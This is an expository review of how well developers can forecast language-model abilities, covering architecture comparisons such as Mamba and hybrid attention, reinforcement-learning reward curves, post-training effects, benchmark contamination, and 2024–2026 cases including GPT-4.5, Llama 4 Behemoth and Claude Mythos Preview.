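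Zhao, Lu and colleagues found a similar gap without fine-tuning. When a transformer attends to earlier tokens, it normally gives them weights that add up to one, so more weight on one token means less on the others. Sigmoid attention sets each weight independently. In the Tencent experiments, it raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. Another change, to the connections between layers, raised the loss by 13% but lowered the score by only 6 points. The small difference in loss therefore can't explain sigmoid attention's low score, and a nearly correct forecast of its loss would not have predicted that score.

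### Copying and recall in Mamba

Mamba is the best-known case of a design that can match a transformer's loss but lacks some of its abilities. It is a state-space model, which reads a text one token at a time and updates a state, a fixed-size block of numbers. A transformer stores information about every earlier token and searches it whenever it produces a new one, so its memory use and the work per token grow with the length of the text. A state-space model does the same amount of work for every token, but its state can't hold everything in a long text, so it has to discard some information before later tokens show what is needed.

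A model with a fixed-size state must eventually fail to copy longer strings, because the information it has to store grows with the length of the string. A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so a model needs to store 15,600 bits to repeat 1,000 such tokens. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove a version of this limit and show that a two-layer transformer can copy strings exponentially long relative to its size. The transformer does this much as an induction head does, except that it matches the last few tokens instead of only one.

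They also gave published models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one person's number. On long enough lists, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both were trained on The Pile, a large public collection of text, and the Mamba model was better at predicting ordinary text. The proof doesn't fully account for this result, because a large Mamba model's state contains millions of numbers, enough in principle to store a phone book. The model apparently had not learned to do so accurately.

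A hypothetical example shows how a model can have such a weakness without having a higher overall loss. Suppose that a model can predict 2% of tokens only by looking up a detail from earlier in the text. A transformer gives the right token a probability of 0.90 in these places, and a state-space model gives it 0.45. This raises the state-space model's overall loss by 0.014, but it can match the transformer's loss by predicting the other 98% of tokens slightly better. If a phone number takes ten tokens, each as hard to predict as those 2%, the transformer gets the whole number right 35% of the time and the state-space model 0.03% of the time.

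So the results on Mamba fit the measurements of Mayilvahanan and colleagues but not the broad conclusion drawn from them. At the same loss, the two designs perform about equally on questions about common sense and science, but they differ on copying and recall, which the nine benchmarks did not test. A developer can reuse the old design's curve for abilities that both designs acquire in similar ways, but has to work out which ones those are.

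Theory helped in this case, because anyone who knew that Mamba's state has a fixed size could have expected it to have trouble with long lists and guessed that a few attention layers would help. Researchers at NVIDIA tested this with models of 8 billion parameters (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024, *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*). Models built only from Mamba layers matched the transformer on many tasks but lagged on those that depend on copying or on learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid in which about 7% of the layers were attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. The theory did not predict the size of that gain, or how much a model without attention would lose on an exam such as MMLU.

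### MiniMax's return to full attention

In January 2025 the Chinese company MiniMax released a commercial hybrid model, MiniMax-Text-01, with 456 billion parameters. Seven of every eight attention layers used lightning attention, which needs less computation and keeps a summary of fixed size, and the eighth used full attention. MiniMax returned to full attention in every layer of M2, its next large language model for general use, released in October 2025.

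Haohai Sun, who led the pretraining, explained the decision in a post titled *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* He wrote that MiniMax's small hybrid models had done as well as full attention on the benchmarks in use at the time, including MMLU and a test of long texts. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at complex reasoning that connects several pieces of information. MiniMax then devised a substitute measure for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on that measure. But the team did not know whether the measure would still track real performance in an even larger model, or whether the hybrid had other undiscovered weaknesses.

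Sun also says that harder tasks require more compute before an experiment shows any difference between two designs, yet companies study more efficient attention because their compute is limited. Some of his reasons were unrelated to ability. The software for full attention was more mature, and the more efficient methods did not yet work well with several techniques for running models quickly.

The post gives no scores for the larger comparison, so outsiders can't tell how big the deficit was or whether better training could have removed it. Other companies have reached different conclusions. Moonshot AI, for example, reported in the same month that its hybrid Kimi Linear beat full attention in matched comparisons. The MiniMax account is therefore weak evidence against hybrids in general, but better evidence that forecasting is difficult, because the company tested small versions of the design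 on sensible benchmarks and still found the important weakness only in a much larger model.

### Comparing designs with very small models

Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic about small experiments and blame many of the failures on poor tuning. They needed 256 combinations of hyperparameters at each size to get an accurate scaling law, and 16 were too few to show one at all. Too little tuning can distort a comparison of architectures more than it distorts an ordinary forecast, because the developer usually knows good settings for the old design but has to guess them for the new one.

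Small models need more tuning because fewer settings work well for them. Lourie and colleagues drew settings at random and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. For models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of settings did, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. At these rates, four random tries have a 28% chance of including a good setting for the smaller model and 73% for the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73%.

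Small runs take little compute. If training text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or about 65,000 with 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues tried their method on an old question about where to put normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network to keep them from growing or shrinking too much. The original transformer of 2017 applied them after each attention or feed-forward layer (post-norm). Later designs moved them in front (pre-norm), and researchers took nearly three years to settle on that. Lourie and colleagues tested 128 settings for pre-norm at each of three sizes, 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. For post-norm they tested about 512 settings at each of the two smaller sizes and 128 at the largest. By their calculation,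 all of this took less compute than five runs with a billion parameters.

They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest. Pre-norm scaled better over this range, and post-norm was harder to tune at every stage. They also plotted scores on some easy benchmarks against the loss, and both designs followed the same trend. This supports the claim that equal loss means equal ability, but the test was easy to pass because the two designs have the same attention mechanism.

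The extrapolation to larger models was less clear. When Lourie and colleagues assumed that both designs had the same floor, pre-norm stayed ahead, but when they fitted a separate floor for each, post-norm eventually overtook it at sizes they had not tested. They could not tell from the small runs which assumption was right, because estimates of the floor varied widely from one sample of runs to another. They chose pre-norm because it was ahead where they had data and was easier to tune. This choice was sensible and matches the field's, but they already knew what the field had chosen when they designed the test.

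HybridNorm shows that such a test can miss a failure that appears only in a larger model. It uses pre-norm for the attention layers and post-norm for the feed-forward layers. It was one of only two clear successes at 1.2 billion parameters, but the larger version, which had 28 layers instead of 24, broke down. Zhao, Lu and colleagues think the cause was a known weakness of post-norm, which lets the numbers inside the network vary more as layers are added. A scaling law fitted to runs that finish normally cannot predict that a larger run will break down.

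### Judging a change from its description

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested how well human experts and a language model could predict which of two research ideas would work better. They collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for the same task, and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. On pairs about language processing, 25 human experts were right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers. It was right 64.4% of the time on the language-processing pairs and 77% of the time on the full test set.

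The fine-tuned model had learned something useful, since language models without this training did no better than chance. But its accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%, so it chose the worse idea more than a third of the time. The test also covers many kinds of research ideas, not just architectures, and the model only has to pick the better idea, not predict how much better it is. A developer deciding whether to pay for a new design needs to know the size of the gain and whether it will hold in a larger model.

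Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, ask for more precise forecasts. Their benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real training runs. The forecaster, usually a language model, is given the first 20% of a run's curve along with the run's settings, a description and parts of the code, and must predict the rest of the curve. A forecast no better than repeating the last value scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. On loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66, while the best program that extended the curve from its early part alone scored 0.62. So most of the useful information was in the early part of the curve, which a developer doesn't have before training begins.

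One smaller experiment comes closer to testing whether a change can be judged from its description. The researchers trained 72 models of 124 million parameters, half of them with a code change that stopped updates to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) after step 150. The change took effect only after the first 20% of the run, so its effect did not appear in the part of the loss curve shown to the models making the predictions. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly named the better run in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at the end of the visible part would have been right in only 46% of them. GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116.

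This forecast is good on size as well as direction, but it is less evidence than 36 correct answers suggest, because all the pairs involved the same change, repeated with three learning rates, two training schedules and six seeds. Freezing part of a model early in training is also an obvious handicap, and its effects are well documented. On 200 ordinary runs from the benchmark, adding the description or the code gave no consistent improvement. No forecaster could reliably identify in advance the runs that would fail, such as HybridNorm.

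Adding evidence from similar runs helped most. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of the three most similar past runs, its error on loss curves fell by 39%, and the benefit was larger when those runs were more similar. A developer with a new architecture has few such runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues say that forecasting results for designs nobody has run is a later step. For those designs, a forecaster would have to reason from how the design works, as people could with Mamba's fixed-size state.

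## Forecasting the effects of training after pretraining

OpenAI tested GPT-3 straight after pretraining, so its scores reflected only what it had learned by predicting text. Companies now train their models further before releasing them, and much of the models' ability at mathematics, programming and long tasks comes from this post-training. Even a perfect forecast of the pretraining loss would therefore only partly predict what a released model can do.

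### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Post-training includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical setup for mathematics. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of +1 if the result is right and −1 if it is wrong. If four answers are right, the average reward is −0.5. The right answers are then 1.5 above average and the wrong ones 0.5 below, so training makes the right ones more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

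How well this works depends on what the model can already do. If it solves a problem in 5% of attempts, it has a 56% chance of producing at least one right answer in 16 tries. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is 1.6%.

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). According to Khatri and colleagues, that was 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

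### Curves of reward against compute

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the progress of reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R is the average share of correct answers. R₀ is the starting value of R, and A is the ceiling R approaches as C grows. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. The researchers measured R on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 answers to each.

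Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours for the whole study. In the longest run, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000, leaving out roughly the first 1,500, when the reward rises too fast for the formula. The rest of the run followed the curve closely. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger model from Meta, and used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to predict its progress up to 45,000. In shorter runs with the smaller model, they predicted the result at 16,000 GPU-hours from the first 8,000. In these runs, the curve could therefore predict later progress once a third to a half of the training was done.

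The forecast depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the first half of the longest run implied that the model would eventually get every problem right. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74%. The S-curve gave a ceiling of 64.5% with or without those hours, and the run levelled off near 65%.

Predicting the second half of such a run is relatively easy because most of the improvement comes early. Suppose a model starts at 30%, the ceiling is 65%, Cmid is 5,000 GPU-hours and B is 1. The model reaches 61.8% after 50,000 GPU-hours and 63.3% after 100,000. Someone who predicted no improvement after the first 50,000 would be off by only 1.5 points. The curve is most useful for showing the developer that more of the same training won't help much.

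The ceiling is harder to predict before the run starts, because it depends on details of the method. Three runs with the same method gave ceilings within about 2 points of each other. But in one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% just by calculating the numbers in the model's last layer more precisely. Letting the model write longer answers slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling, so a developer who compared the two length limits too early would have chosen the one with the lower ceiling. Some methods also become unstable during training. Khatri and colleagues' original method did so after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when the model's answers were so long that more than 10% of them hit the length limit.

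The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the curves work on other tests. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and some programming. They fitted the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to each run. Then they continued both runs to step 350, bringing the total compute to nearly twice what it was at step 200.

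Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas often fitted about equally well, so a developer at that point could not have known which to trust. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off like the S-curve. Forecasts of mathematics scores and of the average over all tests were reliable, but forecasts for programming and planning were much less reliable. The average was also steadier than the individual scores, as it is in pretraining.

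Side effects on other abilities are even harder to forecast. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Google's Gemma on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

### Forecasting from the base model

Developers would like to know how well reinforcement learning will work before paying for it. One approach is to predict this from the model's loss at the end of pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested this with chess, where they could control all the training data. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, pretraining loss predicted performance well. Models that had seen more tokens in pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning.

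Chess is a favourable case for forecasting because the models all learned from similar data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper on training robots, reviews earlier research which found that language models with similar pretraining losses can differ substantially after fine-tuning. It also cites a finding that pretraining a model for longer can make it worse after fine-tuning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a more extreme case where researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 on text that included no English. Within 2,000 steps, the model had almost completely lost its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, although nothing in the loss curve showed this. Mixing in some English preserved over 94% of the ability.

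Testing the base model may predict its performance after further training better than its loss does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compares how many problems a model solves within k attempts before and after reinforcement learning. Models that did better beforehand generally did better afterwards. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reward right answers that the model sometimes gives.

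The score after fine-tuning is less dependable, although it comes closer to the end of training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model repeatedly on the same examples can greatly improve its score but leave it less room to improve in reinforcement learning, so it sometimes ends up worse. With more fine-tuning examples, Mistral models scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, while Qwen3 models scored much higher before it but no higher after it.

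If reinforcement learning only made existing skills more reliable, a developer could find all of a model's future abilities by giving the base model enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning is limited in this way. On mathematics, the base model usually solved more problems within 1,024 attempts than the trained model did, which suggests that training added no new abilities and made some rare solutions rarer. On BoxNet, a planning task, the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after training.

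They also compared the methods the Qwen model used before and after training on 240 questions, with 16 answers to each. After training, it used fewer different methods per question, but 12.7% of its answers used a method that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 answers to that question. The base model might have used those methods with more attempts, but a developer who had looked at only 16 answers would have missed them.

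### What a given amount of pretraining can lead to

All these methods need a base model that already exists. Before pretraining, a developer might ask what score a model with a certain amount of compute could reach after good post-training. Zhang and colleagues estimate this from other people's models, in a method they call prescriptive scaling. They used about 5,000 existing sets of results, mostly from a public leaderboard for openly available models, and tested another 2,400 models themselves. For each of six benchmarks they fitted the curve

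limit = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the base model's pretraining compute. The limit rises from y₀ towards y₀ + L, while a and β set where and how steeply it rises.

Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve near the top of the scores, whereas an ordinary fit would run through the middle. They penalized the curve 49 times as much for each point a model scored above it as for each point a model scored below it, so about 2% of the models lie above the best-fitting curve. They did not use the very highest scores because unusual results were common in every model family. The table gives their estimates for 10^24 FLOP, about three times GPT-3's compute.

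| Benchmark | Estimated limit after post-training |
|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% |
| BBH (difficult tasks from BIG-Bench) | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 56.3% |
| MATH, hardest level (competition mathematics) | 53.9% |
| MuSR (reasoning in several steps about a story) | 53.5% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% |

As noted earlier, these ceilings mostly held for models released in the next three months, but they kept rising in mathematics. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, and on most benchmarks the ceilings fitted to it were still above the best scores of the 2,400 additional models, which were released up to March 2026. Most of the exceptions were in mathematics. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a ceiling that was much too high would also stay above the new scores.

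In mathematics, the limit rose mainly for models with a lot of pretraining compute. The earlier estimate of a rise from 3% to 94% was for models with 13 billion parameters, but it did not hold compute fixed, and developers can train a small model on far more text than they used to. Part of that rise may therefore come from longer pretraining instead of better post-training.

Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with the limits of performance after post-training. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, so post-training adds little there and a forecast based on pretraining accounts for most of the final score. They were far below the limits on competition mathematics and instruction following.

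Almost all models score below the limit, some by a lot, so it doesn't predict how a particular model will score. Base models with more compute sometimes scored lower than ones with less. A developer can use the limit to judge whether a target is realistic, as long as post-training methods don't change much. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the limits, and their only remedy is to fit the curves again after that happens.

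### Training on material that resembles the test

Some of the difference in benchmark scores between models trained with equal compute comes from how closely their training data resembled the benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. For example, a developer might include multiple-choice questions in the pretraining text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. This is different from cheating by training on the test questions themselves.

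Researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on the math word problems of GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K, and both gaps shrank to half a point.

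This could mean that fine-tuning hides real differences between the models. To check, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models, which gained 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the newer models' lead. They also tested the models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in two formats. Newer and older models did about equally well when scored by the probability they gave each answer's text, but the newer ones led by 11 or 12 points when the models had to pick a letter, as on MMLU. The questions were the same in both formats, so the newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests and did not know much more.

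On GSM8K, by contrast, a model that improves because it has practised on similar word problems really can solve more of them, which benefits users. But the gain came from the choice of training data, so a forecaster who knew only the amount of compute would have missed it.

Training on the test task also affects whether an ability seems to emerge suddenly. The researchers fine-tuned the older models on increasing numbers of multiple-choice questions and estimated how much pretraining compute a model needed before its MMLU score rose above chance.

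| Fine-tuning examples | Pretraining compute at which scores begin to rise (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| none | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10^21 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10^21 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10^20 |

After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at less than a twentieth of the original compute. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* uses this shift to forecast thresholds. The trend also became more regular, with a straight line against the logarithm of compute accounting for 63% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 95% afterwards.

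The sharp rise on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, so all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain it. Their results suggest that small models had learned some of the answers but not how to pick a letter. That supports the more ordinary explanation of the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by training the small models on the same data mixture as the large one. People who compare different companies' models usually can't, because they don't know what was in the training data. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for the problem, the improvement they measured since November 2023 in scores at a given amount of compute shrank to a sixth of its original size.

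### Longer reasoning, more attempts and tools

Even after all training has finished, users can raise a model's scores by changing how they use it. The sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the scores of GPT-3 models, and there are now several ways to make a model reason for longer. *CoScale-RL* (2026) mentions one that adds the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning so that it continues. Developers can also cut overlong reasoning short, as Khatri and colleagues did by inserting a sentence to tell the model that time was up and ask for a final answer.

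A model's accuracy can improve predictably as it reasons for longer. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a formula to existing data on how a model's error rate in a mathematics contest falls as it writes more tokens of reasoning, and reports that the formula extrapolates accurately. A developer who has measured a model's score at several reasoning lengths may therefore be able to predict its score at a longer one.

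Users can also let the model try many times. The base Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues tested solved 3.8% of BoxNet problems in one attempt but 34% within 1,024 attempts. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the single-attempt score only to 9.9%, so repeated attempts helped more than the extra training did. However, users benefit only if they have some way to recognize the right answer. This is often easy for a program, which they can run, but hard for legal advice.

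Nobody could have calculated the 34% from the 3.8%, because the model had a fair chance of solving some problems and almost no chance of solving most. If it had had a 3.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 attempts. To forecast the benefit of repeated attempts, a developer has to measure the success rate on each problem separately, even when that rate is very low.

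Tools can change the task a model has to do. GPT-3 usually failed at five-digit addition and subtraction. With a calculator attached, it would only have had to copy the two numbers and choose the operation. Even an accurate forecast of its arithmetic without the calculator would be little help in predicting what people could do with GPT-3 and a calculator together.

When training ends, a developer can know how a model performs with particular prompts, tools and limits on reasoning and attempts, but not the best performance anyone will get from it. The developer can estimate this better by testing the model with long reasoning, many attempts and good tools, and by fine-tuning a copy on the task in question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that scaling laws for models fine-tuned in this way may be more suitable for safety purposes. How much room the developer should leave for later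 improvements depends partly on how it releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can limit reasoning and attempts, and can withdraw access if users find a dangerous new technique. If it publishes the parameters, other people can fine-tune the model and connect it to any tools they like.

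## Whether developers are still surprised: cases from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's researchers predicted GPT-3's loss well but didn't foresee that it would be able to write Python. Developers have since learned to forecast some benchmark scores, but the record from 2024 to 2026 doesn't show whether they are surprised less often. New models still turned out worse, better or stranger than people expected, and companies publish too few of their forecasts for anyone to work out how often this happens.

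A result counts as a surprise only if it differs from what the developers or other experts expected, so a model can disappoint its users without surprising its developers. There is often little evidence of those expectations.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which its staff had called Orion, in February 2025, almost two years after GPT-4. In November 2024, NDTV's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are struggling to build more advanced AI*, a Bloomberg News report, cited two unnamed people who said that Orion had missed the performance OpenAI wanted. According to the report, Orion did badly on programming questions it had not been trained on, and OpenAI did not consider it as big an improvement as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* relays a similar account from The Information, whose sources said that Orion was better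 at language but not consistently better at programming.

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, gave a very different account on the day of the release. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in the interview *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that OpenAI had projected GPT-4.5's performance from all its earlier models, and that it performed as projected. Asked whether the returns from scaling were shrinking, he said that "we are seeing the same returns".

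Both accounts could be true if they refer to different predictions. In April 2025, three members of the GPT-4.5 team discussed the project in a video with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and their comments about the loss agree with Chen's. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes one of them as saying that developers can predict the loss on held-out text, and that a lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". The team claimed to be able to predict the loss, but not to know beforehand what a given fall in loss would do for users. OpenAI has not published the forecast or the final figure, so outsiders cannot check the claim about predicting the loss.

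The choice of test text matters here too. The team said that OpenAI's internal code was still its best test set because the code was not on the internet, so the model could not have memorized it. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, disputes this. According to the analysis, OpenAI saw promising signs in its experiments for GPT-4.5, then realized midway through the run that its programmers had copied parts of the internal code from public sources and that the model had memorized those parts. SemiAnalysis gives no source for this. If the account is right, the measured loss was too low for a while, and a forecast based on it would have been too optimistic about new code.

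People disagree about how capable OpenAI expected the model to be overall. Two former employees told Kahn (*OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, 2025) that OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5 and renamed it when it did not improve enough across the board. But a member of the team said in the video that each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase, and that the project aimed for only a tenfold one. By that convention, the model was planned as a half step towards GPT-5. Chen said that OpenAI chose the name after finding that the model "aligns with what 4.5 would be", which doesn't settle the disagreement.

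The blogger tmychow made an outside estimate in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, fitting benchmark scores against pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, all released within eight months. The post assumed that GPT-4 had used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 ten times as much. On these assumptions, GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the trend predicted, or better. The extrapolation is fairly short, since GPT-4.5's assumed compute is less than seven times that of the largest Llama model. But OpenAI had not disclosed either compute figure, and as a reader of the post pointed out, post-training had improved between the two GPT models and may have become more focused on the benchmarks. Some of GPT-4.5's score may therefore come from better post-training.

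If GPT-4.5 was on the trend, its poor reception needs another explanation. According to tmychow, people compared it with models that had not existed when OpenAI planned it. By 2025, better post-training had enabled much smaller models to match GPT-4, and reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.5 in mathematics and programming. One of these, o3-mini, cost about a fiftieth as much to use. A developer could have forecast GPT-4.5's performance correctly in 2023 and still have misjudged the demand for it.

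Programming is the clearest case of an ability that fell short. Bloomberg's sources partly blamed a shortage of programming data. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic, and saw this as a disaster. This is his inference, but it agrees with what the unnamed sources said before the release.

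GPT-4.5 also had abilities that nobody had listed. Altman had warned of this in a *Financial Times* interview quoted by Thompson, saying that until OpenAI trained GPT-5, predicting its new abilities was "like a fun guessing game for us". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of the team's video, quotes a speaker who says the finished model had nuanced abilities that were not on anyone's "bingo card". The speakers mention common sense and an understanding of context. These abilities are hard to check because nobody defined a test for them in advance, and a proud developer could easily see them in any new model. The team also said that people liked GPT-4.5 much more than it had expected, which is hard to reconcile with the disappointment in the press.

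The team was least able to predict how the training run itself would go. It had started preparing a year ahead and had done several large trial runs, but it still began with unresolved problems. Hardware failed often in the early stages, and different parts of the design scaled in ways the team had not anticipated. When several faults with different symptoms appeared, the team voted on the likely cause. The explanation with the fewest votes was correct. A single bug in a widely used software library, in a routine that adds up numbers, had caused all of the faults.

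### Other models that fell short

Bloomberg's report describes two more disappointments from the same months. Three people said Google's next Gemini model was not meeting the company's expectations. One person said Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Opus and found that it improved on the previous Opus by less than it should have, given its size and cost. Google said it was pleased with its progress, and Anthropic declined to comment.

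If all three reports are accurate, the failures of prediction they describe are related, because the companies were using similar methods and were all running short of new, high-quality text written by people. A forecaster who missed this shortage would have been too optimistic about all three models.

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is a more complete failure. In April 2025, while the model was still training, Meta's head of generative AI announced that it beat GPT-4.5 and two other leading models on several science and mathematics benchmarks (reproduced by Willison). A month later, Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relayed a report that Meta had postponed the release until the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Meta never released it, and Lockwood, in *Llama 4*, attributes this to poor performance.

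Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters, but it was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the network. Lockwood gives 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion training tokens. At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to at least 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 1.4 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. Any large improvement would therefore have had to come mostly from the new design, better data or better post-training, whose effects are harder to forecast than those of compute.

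SemiAnalysis blames both the design and the data. Behemoth used chunked attention, which divides a text into blocks. In most layers, a token could use only earlier tokens in its own block. If the blocks are 8,000 tokens long, a 12,000-token chain of reasoning is split in two, and the first token of the second block can't directly use anything in the first. A few layers with full attention carried information between blocks, but SemiAnalysis thinks there were too few of them for a reasoning model.

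The second problem was how the network assigned tokens to experts, the alternative sub-networks in each layer. In most such models, each token goes to the experts that suit it best. Meta began with the reverse, where each expert takes the tokens that suit it best. With 16 experts and 8,000 tokens, each expert might take 500. This spreads the work evenly during training, but the model writes answers one token at a time, so each expert then has few tokens to select from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through training. According to SemiAnalysis, this left the model clearly worse than if Meta had used the usual method throughout. Meta also switched to text from its own web crawler during the run and had trouble cleaning it and removing duplicates.

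This account is an outside reconstruction that Meta has not confirmed. If it is right, Behemoth is weak evidence that models are unpredictable, because Meta did little of the testing that might have revealed the problems. SemiAnalysis says that Meta adopted some design changes without testing each one separately, and lacked the tests of long texts that would have exposed the weakness of chunked attention. MiniMax, by contrast, had tested its hybrid design on small models and still missed a weakness. Meta had forecast a benchmark score for Llama 3 from runs with less than a thousandth of its compute, but that model had a conventional design.

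### The cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access to a limited group of organisations through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their software before others had a similar model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, explain the decision in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They call the model's ability to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw, a "step-change" over earlier models. They were worried most by its ability to turn several flaws into building blocks and combine these into a complete attack.

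Anthropic says it did not train Claude Mythos Preview for its security skills, which it called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in Rathod, 2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* also reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks.

To find or repair a security flaw, a programmer has to understand what a piece of code does in unusual circumstances. A company that trains a model to be much better at programming should therefore expect it to get better at both. GPT-3's ability to write Python was a similar case, except that OpenAI had not tested for it, whereas by 2026 Anthropic was routinely testing its models for cyber skills and could measure the improvement before release.

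Whether the improvement surprised Anthropic is less clear. "Step-change" describes an improvement over earlier models, not over a forecast, and Anthropic has published no forecast of the model's cyber skills. Its decision to withhold its best model from most customers is better evidence of surprise, because doing so gives up revenue. But if Anthropic had predicted the skills, it might have planned the restricted release months in advance.

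The model seems to have been above the earlier trend. Anthropic's system card, which reports its tests of the model, describes a "striking leap" over the previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks. Anthropic also keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Rathod, progress on that index had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date used to separate the earlier trend from the later one. A range this wide is little use for forecasting the next model.

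Part of the uncertainty comes from a lack of hard tests. In such indexes, a model's benchmark score follows an S-curve as its ability rises. If the curve has a steepness of 1, a model whose ability rises from the benchmark's difficulty to one point above it goes from 50% to 73%. A rise from three points above to four lifts the score only from 95% to 98%, and a few faulty questions can hide the difference. Rathod notes that most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview. The model had also reached the top of Anthropic's capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a system to find a hidden string.

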